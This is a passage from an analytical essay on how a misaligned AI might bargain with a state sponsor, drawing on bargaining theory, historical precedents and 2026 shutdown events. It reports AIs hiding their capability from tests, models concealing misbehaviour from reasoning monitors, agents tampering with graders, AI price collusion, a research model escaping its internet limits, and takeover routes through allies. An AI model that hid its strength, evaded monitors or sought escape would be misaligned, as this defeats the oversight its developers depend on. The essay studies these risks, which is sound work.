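The rest of the population does badly mainly because Mohseni gives it less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When he gives it the same values as the elite, it needs no care from the AI at θ = 0.5. The example shows how far two groups' interests could diverge, but not that they would.

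### One sponsor instead of all humanity

Like Mohseni's elite, a sponsor is a small part of humanity that has something the AI needs. But an AI looking for a sponsor would be in a weaker bargaining position than the AI in most of his results. That AI would have all the world's resources to itself if bargaining failed, whereas an AI that had just escaped from its developers would have hardly any and might not survive without a deal.

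Mohseni allows for this by assuming that the AI loses some of its output if the two sides fail to agree. If it would lose a fraction γ of its maximum output, the largest share it will give up rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. With θ = 0.85 and γ = 0.1, that limit is 0.25, so the AI would again be willing to give humans the 0.2 they need. If the AI's developers would find and delete it unless it had a sponsor, it would lose everything without a deal, so it would accept any terms that left it something. A technically independent AI could therefore have to accept poor terms until it owned the power plants and factories it needed to operate without humans.

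The AI's bargaining position would improve with each additional state that might take it in. If a second state were willing to offer nearly the same terms, the first could not threaten the AI with deletion. A sponsor would have the upper hand at the start only if it knew it was the AI's sole option.

A small sponsor would also need little reward, for the same reason as the elite. In the example with a productivity of 5, restoring all of humanity to its earlier payoff takes 20% of the world's resources, so a country with 1% of the world's people would need only 0.2%. If that country's help raised the AI's output by 5% of its maximum, the AI could give the country up to 25 times that share without ending up worse off. A pact could therefore make its sponsor rich even at a value of θ that would rule out any good deal for humanity as a whole.

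The other 99% of people would have no part in the bargain. The AI would have no reason to give them anything if they supplied nothing, and it might have to take their resources to compensate its sponsor. Their only leverage would be their ability to harm the AI or the sponsor. Under the model, there is no reason to expect them to share in the gains, and if a sponsor claimed that the deal had been good for people, this would be true only of the sponsor's own people.

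Workers in a state allied with the AI might gain little from the bargain. The state's leaders would control the AI's access to land and electricity, while one power station worker could usually replace another. Because workers, like competing states, could be replaced, the leaders could keep most of the gains and pay them just enough to keep working. Mohseni cites research showing that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. A government funded by an AI could become less accountable for the same reason.

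### What if the sponsor wants to beat a rival?

In Mohseni's model, people care only about their own payoff. A government might also care about who else gets the AI's help. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this by subtracting a rival's capability from a state's own:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The number ψ measures how much a state cares about the rivalry. Suppose an AI's help would add 20 to the capability of whichever state received it. A state with ψ = 0 would value that help at 20, while a state with ψ = 1 that expected its rival to accept would value it at 40, because accepting would also keep 20 away from its rival. The AI could therefore ask the second state for about twice as much in return.

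*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows that a seller can exploit such fears even further. Its main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for these weapons but did not want other countries to buy them. Ukraine agreed to give them up and received large payments from both. In 1994, these included $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons.

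The same logic would let an AI charge states for not helping their rivals. Suppose two states each value an AI's help at 10 and would lose 30 if the other got it. If the AI helped only one, that state would pay up to 40. But if the AI offered to help neither, each would pay up to 30 to stop it from helping the other, so the AI could collect up to 60.

Both states would be better off if they agreed not to deal with the AI. But if one state refused, the other could get the AI's help for slightly less than it was worth, so each would have a small incentive to break the agreement. Jehiel and colleagues show that rivals can usually do better if they can also pay one another to cooperate. But a seller that expects such an agreement can redesign its offer to tempt some of them away.

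This strategy would be harder for an AI than for Ukraine. The theory assumes that the seller has a single item and can commit to its offers. Inspectors can watch someone dismantle a missile, but an AI could secretly give both states the same software. A government that paid the AI not to help a rival would have no good way to check whether it had kept its promise. The government might still pay if it was frightened enough, though probably much less than 30.

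Fear of a rival could also make a government discount the danger of the AI itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a misaligned AI would harm winners and losers alike. Because losing the race would not spare a competitor that harm, the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing. A government that expects its rival to shelter the AI could likewise reason that refusing to do so would not make its own country any safer.

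That reasoning is much weaker if the state that refuses can expect to be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. It finds that self-interest can favour a pause if a *safe loss* is possible, meaning that the rival wins but the losing state comes to no harm. In the earlier example, the government valued its present situation at 100, a deal at 60 and being left out at 20. If a safe loss raised the value of being left out to 60, the government would never do worse by refusing, even if it was certain that its rival would accept. Other states could therefore weaken an AI's offer by promising to protect any state that turned it down.

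### Playing suppliers off against each other

An AI that needed several suppliers could leave each of them worse off for refusing. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studies one party that makes offers to many others whose decisions affect one another. That party keeps the total gain from all the deals minus what the others would have had by refusing. It can therefore profit from making them worse off if they refuse, even if this reduces the total gain. When each deal harms those who stay out, publicly announced offers lead to too many deals.

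Each state that supplied a misaligned AI could make it harder for the remaining states to contain it, so holding out would become less attractive as more states made deals. The AI could then pay each new supplier less than the last, and all of the states might have preferred that none had made a deal.

Talking to each other could sometimes help the suppliers. *Naked Exclusion*, by Landeo and Spier, reports an experiment in which a seller offered buyers contracts that would shut out a competing seller. When the seller had to make everyone the same offer, buyers who could talk beforehand got better terms, and the contracts had less power to shut out the competitor. When the seller could make different offers to different buyers, communication made the seller more likely to divide the buyers by favouring some of them, and more likely to shut out the competitor.

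In the experiment, secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude its competitor profitably. This is mildly reassuring, because a misaligned AI would probably have to approach governments in secret. A government that cannot see what others have signed has less reason to think it is about to be the last one left out. But the participants were choosing between commercial contracts and had no reason to fear the seller.

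### Would the AIs bargain as one?

A sponsor could get better terms if several AIs competed for its help, but not if they agreed to keep their offers low. Mohseni notes that copies of the same model, or systems run by the same developer, might bargain as a single party. Experiments with AI sellers give some evidence about when AI systems act together, though the sellers were trying to keep prices high rather than to keep payments to people low.

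In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Two similar agents that cared about long-term profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap was 10% when one of the agents cared only about the short term, and 7% when one had less information about its competitor. With three similar agents, the gap rose to 36%, but with five it was only 3%.

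A difference in size hardly mattered. When the researchers paired a large model with one less than half its size, the large one led, the small one followed, and prices were 21% above the competitive level. If AIs bidding for a sponsor behaved similarly, the sponsor would do best with many bidders that had different goals and information. It would gain little from having two versions of the same model bid, even if one was much more capable.

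Prices can also stay high without any real agreement. A cartel lasts only if its members punish cheats, so Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether AI agents did this. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its competitor's reaction with its behavior in the original market. Of nine AI agents with no special training for the pricing game, only one punished the cut. Many of the others had reached high prices by following simple rules that ignored their competitors' actions.

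If AIs bidding for a sponsor behaved like most of these agents, the sponsor could offer one of them slightly better terms, and the others might not retaliate. But Tran and Yu also trained small models against an opponent that kept undercutting them, and in four of nine runs the models learned to match its cuts well enough to make undercutting unprofitable. More capable systems might learn to do this more reliably. None of these agents was bargaining for its survival, and an AI that was might try much harder to stop its allies from defecting.

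### Goals that change

The bargaining model assumes that each side's preferences stay the same throughout. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether AI agents keep the goal they are given, in this case maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits in a simulated stock market. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often continued in the same direction.

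People had assigned these goals in a prompt, so the result may not apply to goals that an AI acquired during training. But it does suggest a problem for a sponsor that makes a deal with one AI and later works with its successors. The successors might inherit a changed version of the goals that made the original deal attractive, even if no one intended to deceive the sponsor. Human preferences can change too, and a new government might want to leave its predecessor's pact.

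An AI population's goals could also change because some of its members grow faster than others. Mohseni imagines generous AIs that leave people a share of the resources and selfish ones that leave them nothing. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the selfish ones will spread unless monitors catch and penalise them often enough. For example, if generous AIs leave people 20%, and monitors catch half the selfish AIs and confiscate 30% of what they have, the selfish AIs lose only 15% on average, so they still grow faster and eventually take over the population.

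A sponsor without enough specialists might use other AIs as monitors, but this works only while most of the monitors are generous. If entirely generous monitors would impose an average penalty of 0.4, the average falls to 0.2 once half the AI population is selfish. Beyond that point, selfish AIs spread faster than the monitors can hold them back, leaving the sponsor with AIs that will give it only what they have to.

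## Would the arrangement last as the AI grew stronger?

The terms of a bargain between an AI and a sponsor depend on how much each needs the other when they make it. If the sponsor's supplies helped the AI build its own power plants and chip factories, the AI would need the sponsor less each year, and what it had promised in return would come to seem too much. A sponsor that saw this coming might turn the deal down, or might cut off supplies while losing them would still hurt the AI.

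### The commitment problem

States face the same difficulty with each other. War destroys resources, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect fighting to leave it with 40% of the original resources on average. Both sides would do better with any split that gives each more than 40%.

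Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might still fight, which *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises. The first is that states know their own strength and resolve better than their opponents do, and have an incentive to misrepresent them. The second is the *commitment problem*, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to.

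Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) describes how this can lead to war. To avoid a fight, a party that is weak now but growing must promise its stronger opponent at least as much as the opponent could take by force today. Once the weak party has grown, it may prefer to keep what it promised. If power shifts far and fast enough, the growing party is "certain to want to renege". The opponent foresees this and fights while it is still stronger.

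Some invented figures show how this could happen between a sponsor and an AI. Suppose they have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. A conflict this year would destroy a fifth of the total, leaving 160 for the winner. The sponsor has an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 20% chance next year. Its two options are:

- Fight now: 0.8 × 160 = 128
- Wait: at most 100 this year, plus 0.2 × 80 = 16 next year, or 116 in total

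The sponsor can expect 128 from fighting and the AI 32, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 140 for the sponsor and 60 for the AI. But the sponsor can get at most 100 this year, so at least 40 would have to come next year, when the AI would be stronger and would need to give it only 16. The sponsor therefore fights now, which wastes 40 units. If its chance of winning fell only to 50% next year, it could count on getting 40 then and would have no reason to fight.

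Powell argues that the same mechanism explains conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A sponsor's deliveries to an AI often affect future bargaining power too. Spare pumps keep an AI running without making it much more independent, whereas robots that can build power stations bring the end of the bargain closer. A cautious sponsor might therefore provide electricity and repairs but refuse to provide chipmaking machines or robots, even though the AI would want the robots most.

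Power rarely shifts fast enough between ordinary economies to cause this problem, and *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. AI could be an exception. If a fragment started at a tenth of the size of its sponsor's economy and doubled every year, the pace Binder estimates for full automation, it would be larger than the sponsor's economy within four years. A fragment that still needed human builders would grow more slowly, so the sponsor might seem safe for a long time before the balance changed quickly.

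*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any one state acquires superintelligence. Other countries could see a sponsor and its AI as a single rising power, and they would then have the same reason to act early.

### When would people call a halt?

Mohseni applies this reasoning to humanity and AI. The two sides first make a bargain. People can then halt the development of more independent AI, and both sides keep what the first bargain gave them. If people let development continue, the two sides bargain again under new conditions. People halt development whenever the second bargain would leave them worse off than the first, so their reason to halt it grows with the independence and bargaining power the AI is about to gain.

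In Mohseni's worked example, the AI's capability rises fiftyfold between the two bargains. The AI starts only 20% independent and has little bargaining power, so people first get about 62% of the resources, which gives them a payoff of 0.84. By the second bargain, AI has made people so productive that about 19% of the resources would give them the same payoff. The AI could leave them that much and still achieve about a hundred times as much as before, so both sides could gain from continuing. But an AI with enough bargaining power would not have to leave them 19%, and people who expect this refuse to continue.

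Mohseni tried a grid of values for the AI's later independence and bargaining power. If the AI cares nothing for people, people call a halt at 65% of the grid points, even though both sides could do better. The figure rises to 86% if the AI's care for people is 0.8 on his scale from 0 to 1, because a kinder AI gives people a better first bargain and so they have more to lose from the second. The wasteful halts disappear only when the AI's care exceeds about 0.995. Like his other percentages, these are shares of the grid points, not probabilities.

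An AI could avoid the problem if it could bind itself now to sharing later. Mohseni points out that any mechanism for this would have to keep working even if the AI could later outthink whoever enforces it. The two sides would also have to bargain over the mechanism, so he thinks people should build it while they still have leverage.

A sponsor would have fewer options than humanity has in this model. It could refuse to supply more hardware, but the AI could still improve its software or make progress with copies of itself in other countries. Refusing to go further therefore might not preserve the terms of the first bargain.

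A sponsor's influence could also fade without anyone breaking a promise. In Lo and Zhao's evolutionary model, this can happen even if AI systems get no better at repairing themselves, because there may be so many of them that a limited supply of human repairs makes little difference to each. For example, a sponsor with 2,000 technicians would have much more influence over 100,000 machines than over 10 million.

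Lo and Zhao also find that people have to be good at identifying which systems deserve help. Below a certain accuracy, natural selection favours no helpful behaviour. Checking takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so people are tempted to leave it to others. A government would have an advantage because it could order its technicians to do the checking, but they would still need to be able to tell a helpful system from one that only appeared helpful.

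### Could the AI hide its strength?

A sponsor that planned to stop in time would need to know how capable the AI had become. Mohseni models this as a test. People halt any AI that appears highly capable, and a capable AI can pay a cost to look weak. If *V* is what the AI gains when people let it continue and η is the chance that the test catches it hiding, it hides whenever the cost is less than:

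(1 − η) × *V*

If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and the test catches 30% of AIs that hide, the AI benefits from hiding as long as the disadvantages of hiding add up to less than 7.

Hiding strength works only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because otherwise people would distrust every AI that looked weak. Suppose a sponsor gains 1 from a weak AI and loses an average of 4 from a strong one, and that one AI in five is strong. If strong AIs showed their strength, the sponsor would accept only weak ones and gain 0.8 on average. If they all hide it and the test catches 30% of them, the average gain falls to 0.24. That is still better than the 0 it would get by turning every AI away, so the sponsor keeps accepting AIs that look weak, even though it knows some of them are strong.

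An AI with good intentions would also hide its strength if it expected people to halt it for being strong. The sponsor could therefore learn little about an AI's intentions from finding that it had hidden its abilities. Mohseni concludes that people should not decide whether to halt an AI on capability alone, since doing so gives every capable AI a reason to hide its abilities.

Some evidence from existing systems suggests that a sponsor could not assume a test would measure an AI's abilities accurately. Mohseni cites researchers who got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to conceal it. They also describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool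 or tamper with the system that graded them. Fooling a grader usually means trying to look better, so this is only indirect evidence that an AI would try to look weak.

An AI would find it harder to hide that it no longer needed people than to hide how intelligent it was. AI Impacts argues that people are much more likely to notice an AI running its own power grid than one lying about its goals. A sponsor could count the AI's robots, visit its factories and see which jobs still needed people. It would be harder to judge how quickly the AI could take over those jobs if it tried, because it might have designs for a chip factory and software for robots ready long before it built the factory or the robots.

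### A sponsor's yearly choice

A simple calculation shows why a sponsor might carry on despite the danger. Suppose it earns 10 a year from the arrangement. Let *q* now stand for the probability that the AI becomes independent that year and turns on it, at a cost to the sponsor of 50. If the sponsor stops, it earns nothing, and a rival takes over with probability *r*. The AI then poses the same risk from the rival's territory. The two options are worth:

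- Continue: 10 − 50*q*
- Stop: −50*qr*

Continuing is better if:

10 > 50*q*(1 − *r*)

With no rival, the sponsor should stop once *q* is above 0.2. If a rival has an even chance of taking over, the limit rises to 0.4. At *r* = 0.8 it reaches 1, so the sponsor would never do better by stopping, even if it were sure that the AI would turn on it that year.

A sponsor can therefore rationally continue an arrangement that it expects to lose from, if it expects to lose more by stopping. If *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5, continuing is worth −5 and stopping is worth −7.5.

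The limits depend heavily on how bad the loss would be. A cost of 50, or five years' income, might be realistic for losing a valuable industry, but losing the country would be much worse. The table compares the two.

| Chance that a rival takes over | Limit on *q* if the loss is 50 | Limit on *q* if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 |

The calculation treats each year separately, although the risk would probably grow, so even a sponsor that always followed the rule could easily stop too late. Suppose *q* is 2% in the first year and doubles every year. With a loss of 50 and no rival, the sponsor would stop after four years, just before the risk rose to 32%. By then, the chance that the AI had already turned on it would be 27%. With an even chance of a rival taking over, the sponsor would continue for a fifth year, and the total risk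 would be 51%.

The sponsor's supplies would contribute to the growing risk, and a rival might take years to replace them or have less to offer. If the AI were only half as likely to become independent with the rival's help as with the sponsor's, the limit at *r* = 0.8 would fall from 1 to 0.33. Stopping would then be worthwhile at many levels of risk, even if a rival was eager to take over.

Location could also matter, because an AI in the sponsor's own territory, perhaps running its air defences, could harm the sponsor more than one in another country. If the loss were 50 with the AI at home but 20 with a rival hosting it, the limit at *r* = 0.8 would be 0.29. But an AI might punish a sponsor that abandoned it more severely than a country that had never helped it. The calculation leaves this out and assumes that the sponsor could stop helping the AI.

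The sponsor also wouldn't know either probability, and an AI that wanted to keep its sponsor would have reason to understate *q* and exaggerate *r*. The sponsor's leaders might also value the outcomes differently from everyone else in the country. If they had come to power with the AI's help and expected to go to prison without it, they would continue the arrangement at far higher levels of risk than their citizens would accept.

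### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, are more hopeful that people and misaligned AI systems could keep a lasting peace. They begin with a conflict in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000.

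A contract not to attack would not solve this problem, because a side that destroyed or captured the courts would not have to fear a lawsuit. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for harm. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides a little better off.

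In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack, and it can keep trading. Both sides then have a reason to keep the peace. They could still fight if each expected the other to attack, but Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling that people intended to cooperate.

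They also point to evidence from human conflicts that trade can reduce conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies also find that trade makes war between states less likely. But in all these cases, neither side was about to stop needing the other altogether.

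Salib and Goldstein's figure of 1,667 trades leaves out the possibility that trade will end. If there is a chance *h* after each trade that the AI will need nothing more from people, it can expect 1/*h* trades in total, worth 3/*h*. That is more than 5,000 only if *h* is below 0.06%. The exact number matters little, since thousands of trades could happen in a minute in a busy market. But for the arrangement to last, the trade an AI still expects must be worth more than what it could seize.

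Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal can keep people safe in the long run only if human labour remains valuable to AI. They think this labour could stay valuable for a long time, even if AI becomes better at everything, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on jobs like maintaining servers. But they exclude the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and would risk little by attacking them.

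Trade could also help an AI reach that point, because it could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to its rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and could require them to record how they use computing power. People could also keep a deterrent, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over.

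Mohseni replies that any law must still bind the AI after people have lost their leverage. Either another AI, whose attitude to people would matter, or some restraint inside the AI itself would then have to enforce the law. In both cases, people would be relying on an AI to have acceptable goals, which they had hoped the law would make unnecessary.

The proposal also fits a sponsor government badly. The government could give its AI legal rights by decree, but it would control the courts that were supposed to protect them. If the AI ran much of the country's defence, a judgment against the AI might be as hard to enforce as one against the government. Contracts between the AI and local companies might work well for years, but they would not settle who was in charge of the country.

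### Why tax people instead of robbing them?

Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that a superintelligence might spare people even if no court or government could punish it. He imagines one that cares nothing for people but wants zinc, which they own. It could take all the zinc at once, but people would then have little reason to produce more. It might do better to take part of their output every year, like a dictator who wants a steady income from taxes.

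Suppose it can seize 100 units of zinc this year and only 10 a year after that, or collect 40 every year. Let δ be the value it places on zinc a year from now compared with zinc today. In Thompson's model, taxing is at least as good as stealing if:

δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

The AI will therefore tax people if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more likely to rob people.

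Competition between AIs could also restrain them. If people could move to the territory of another AI that took less from them, the first AI would have to leave them enough to make them stay. A sponsor's citizens might be able to move if its borders were open, but the sponsors most likely to accept a deal are also among the most likely to stop people from leaving.

However, patience protects people only if the AI expects to keep wanting what they produce. Suppose it values next year's zinc at 95% of this year's, but there is a 30% chance each year that it will stop needing human output. Next year's zinc is then worth only 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5%, as much to it as this year's. That is just below two-thirds, so the AI steals. An AI could care a great deal about the distant future and still rob its sponsor because it expects to stop needing the sponsor's output.

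Thompson also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take from people. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. If trading is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8, the AI will pay as long as it values a later delivery at least 80% as much as an immediate one. But if the AI can make everything for itself, ignoring people may be worth 10 too, and then it won't pay, however patient it is.

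Thompson treats a self-sufficient AI as a separate case. It would have little reason to steal, but it could still harm people as a side effect of its activities, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to do less harm. They may have little to offer an AI that already has everything it needs, although it might accept more of something it could not get enough of.

Even when Thompson's argument holds, it should reassure a sponsor only partly. In his model, people do worse when an AI taxes them than when it trades with them, and he notes that the same reasoning could apply to slavery. A sponsor might keep supplying an AI for decades after the bargain had ended, no longer paid but without the power to refuse.

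### Cortés and his allies

Local groups helped the Spanish conquer Mexico, and the Spanish later came to dominate them. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses this case to argue that a small AI could take over much of the world without overwhelming technology. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI.

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He won allies among groups that resented Aztec rule, most importantly the city of Tlaxcala, which sheltered his men after they fled the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. When he returned for the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the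 whole region.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. He suggests that people with AI advisers might likewise defeat people without them, and that the advisers might end up in charge. Cortés's allies in Mexico had enormous leverage over him in 1521, since he could not have taken Tenochtitlan without them, but this did not secure their position once the Aztecs were defeated.

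Some historians would object to treating the Spanish as the main actors. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) emphasises that native groups had their own aims and used the Spanish against local enemies. J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) argues that early European expansion owed much less to military superiority than people often think. Europeans relied on local allies and often deferred to stronger rulers in Asia and Africa. On this view, the Tlaxcalans made a reasonable choice and defeated a hated rival, and the Spanish were less dominant afterwards than they claimed.

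Readers who replied to Kokotajlo's talk added details that support this view. Tlaxcala had a favoured status after the conquest. The Spanish left many local rulers in place, worked through them and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They took a very long time to impose more direct control. The bargain therefore broke down unevenly, and some of the allies' leaders kept privileges while their people lost independence. A sponsor's government might accept such an outcome even if its citizens would not.

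The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. The Spanish still needed local labour, so they never became independent as a self-sufficient AI would. Smallpox killed many people on all sides during the war, weakening the societies that might have resisted later. The allies also knew very little about Spain, whereas a modern government would have had years of warnings about misaligned AI. But an AI could grow by copying itself, without having to wait for ships as Cortés did.

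### Soviet supplies to Germany, 1939–1941

Soviet trade with Nazi Germany is closer to sponsorship, because a government knowingly supplied a dangerous partner in return for technology. After signing a pact with Germany in August 1939, the Soviet Union helped it get around the British naval blockade. In *Feeding the German Eagle* (1999), the historian Edward Ericson puts Soviet deliveries up to June 1941 at about 1.6 million tonnes of grain and 900,000 tonnes of oil products, along with manganese, rubber and other materials. The Soviet Union received machine tools, sample aircraft and an unfinished cruiser.

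The terms required the Soviet Union to trust its partner. Under a February 1940 agreement, it had 18 months to deliver its goods, while Germany had 27 months to pay for them with its own. Germany fell behind, and the Soviet Union briefly suspended deliveries in 1940. In December 1940, Hitler ordered his army to prepare an invasion, but Soviet supplies kept arriving for another six months. Soviet trains were still crossing the border hours before Germany attacked on 22 June 1941.

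Those supplies helped make the invasion possible. According to Ericson, Germany had about 1.35 million tonnes of oil products in stock that June. Without the Soviet deliveries, and with the same consumption, it would have had less than 450,000. He concludes that Germany could hardly have attacked without Soviet oil, grain, manganese and rubber.

Stalin had reasons to continue that resemble the sponsor's. He wanted time to rearm, and he feared that cutting Germany off would provoke the attack he hoped to delay. Stopping would not have removed the danger, so the income and the extra time could seem worth the risk. He also received many warnings of the invasion but did not believe them. The Soviet Union could see much of Germany's strength but misjudged how Germany intended to use it.

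Germany still depended on Soviet supplies when it attacked. It wanted Soviet grain and oil without needing Stalin's permission. Monteiro and Debs cite research suggesting that trade supports peace only when states do not fear that their partners will cut them off. An AI that feared a cut-off might likewise try to seize its sponsor's power stations and force the staff to keep working, long before it could replace them. The sponsor's calculation above includes only the danger from an AI that has become independent, so it would understate the risk.

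Unlike a small sponsor, the Soviet Union also had a huge army, a vast territory and factories that it could move east, and it eventually won the war. A country whose defences depended on its AI's software might have no chance to recover. Germany grew stronger in 1940 mainly by conquering its neighbours, so withholding Soviet goods would not have stopped its growth. But an AI that relied on a single sponsor for its chips and power would be much easier to hold back, provided the sponsor acted early enough.

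## Could the allies later cut the AI off?

A sponsor that wanted to stop supporting the AI would have to carry out a *cut-off*, withholding the power, parts, staff or protection it had been supplying, and then manage without the AI's work. Events in 2026 suggest that halting an AI can take less than a minute, while learning to do without one can take many months. None of these events involved an AI resisting shutdown, so cutting off one that did resist could take longer.

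### From seconds to years

The quickest way to stop an AI is through the software that runs it. The data centre's operators can refuse to run the AI's programs or disconnect the site from the internet. A disconnected AI would keep running, but it could no longer earn money, direct workers elsewhere or communicate with its copies.

Cutting the electricity is almost as quick if someone opens the breakers inside the building. It takes longer from outside if the site has backup power or its own gas turbines.

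If the staff left, the power would probably fail long before the computers did. A power station might last only hours or days without operators. At the monthly hardware failure rates of 2–5% that IBM reported, an AI with electricity but no repair crew would lose 11–26% of its machines in six months.

| Means | Time to take effect | If the AI has reserves | If copies run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
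| Halting the software | Seconds to minutes | Still works | Stops local copies only |
| Cutting the network | Minutes | Still isolates the site | Other sites stay connected |
| Cutting the power | Minutes from inside, hours or days from outside | Works from inside, but stored fuel delays it from outside | Stops local copies only |
| Withdrawing staff | Days for power stations, months for servers | Robots or other workers could fill some gaps | Other sites keep their staff |
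| Withholding spare parts | Months | Fails until the store runs out | Other sites may have their own suppliers |
| Withholding new chips | Years | Fails for longer still | Other sites may have their own suppliers |

Reserves protect an AI mainly from the slow ways of cutting it off, and copies elsewhere protect it from the fast ones. An AI with both could survive being cut off by any one sponsor, but it would lose whatever it could not copy. If nine-tenths of its chips and all its robots were in that sponsor's country, the surviving copies would have to start again with a tenth of the computing power and no robots.

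Mohseni distinguishes two sources of human leverage, the AI's need for what people supply and people's ability to harm it. Once the AI no longer needs people, only their ability to harm it is left, and he advises preserving that. But it gives them less leverage as the AI grows. If an AI produced 50 units of output, a sponsor who could destroy 10 units could destroy a fifth of its output, but only a fiftieth if it produced 500.

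### Halting models in 2026

OpenAI built a faster way to halt its models after a research model found a gap in the limits on its internet access in September 2026 and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

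OpenAI's new system, Control Room, gives every research job an identification number. Before a model produces output, the software running it checks that the job still has permission. Within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an order to stop a job, the model can no longer produce output for it. This does not depend on the job's own code. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that if Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests, which stops the models.

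The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring program gives the order. In September, the delay between the alert and the shutdown was more than 250 times that long. A government whose economy relied on an AI would probably hesitate longer than a research team before switching it off.

Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research computers, although the company has other ways to take down the models it offers to customers. It could not stop a copy running on a machine that never requested permission. Preventing such copies requires separate measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models test the barriers by trying to break out.

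Governments can also order a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the problem was minor and did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, but the company complied. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

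The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

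The case shows that a state can quickly remove a widely used model if the developer controls access to it and complies. It is much weaker evidence about whether a state could cut off a misaligned AI with a sponsor. The order restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to delete them. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the block was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable capabilities. A sponsor with no substitute might come under even more pressure to turn its AI back on.

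The American government has since gained a more regular way to hold models back. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system, though in October the government had still not published the rules.

### Doing without the AI

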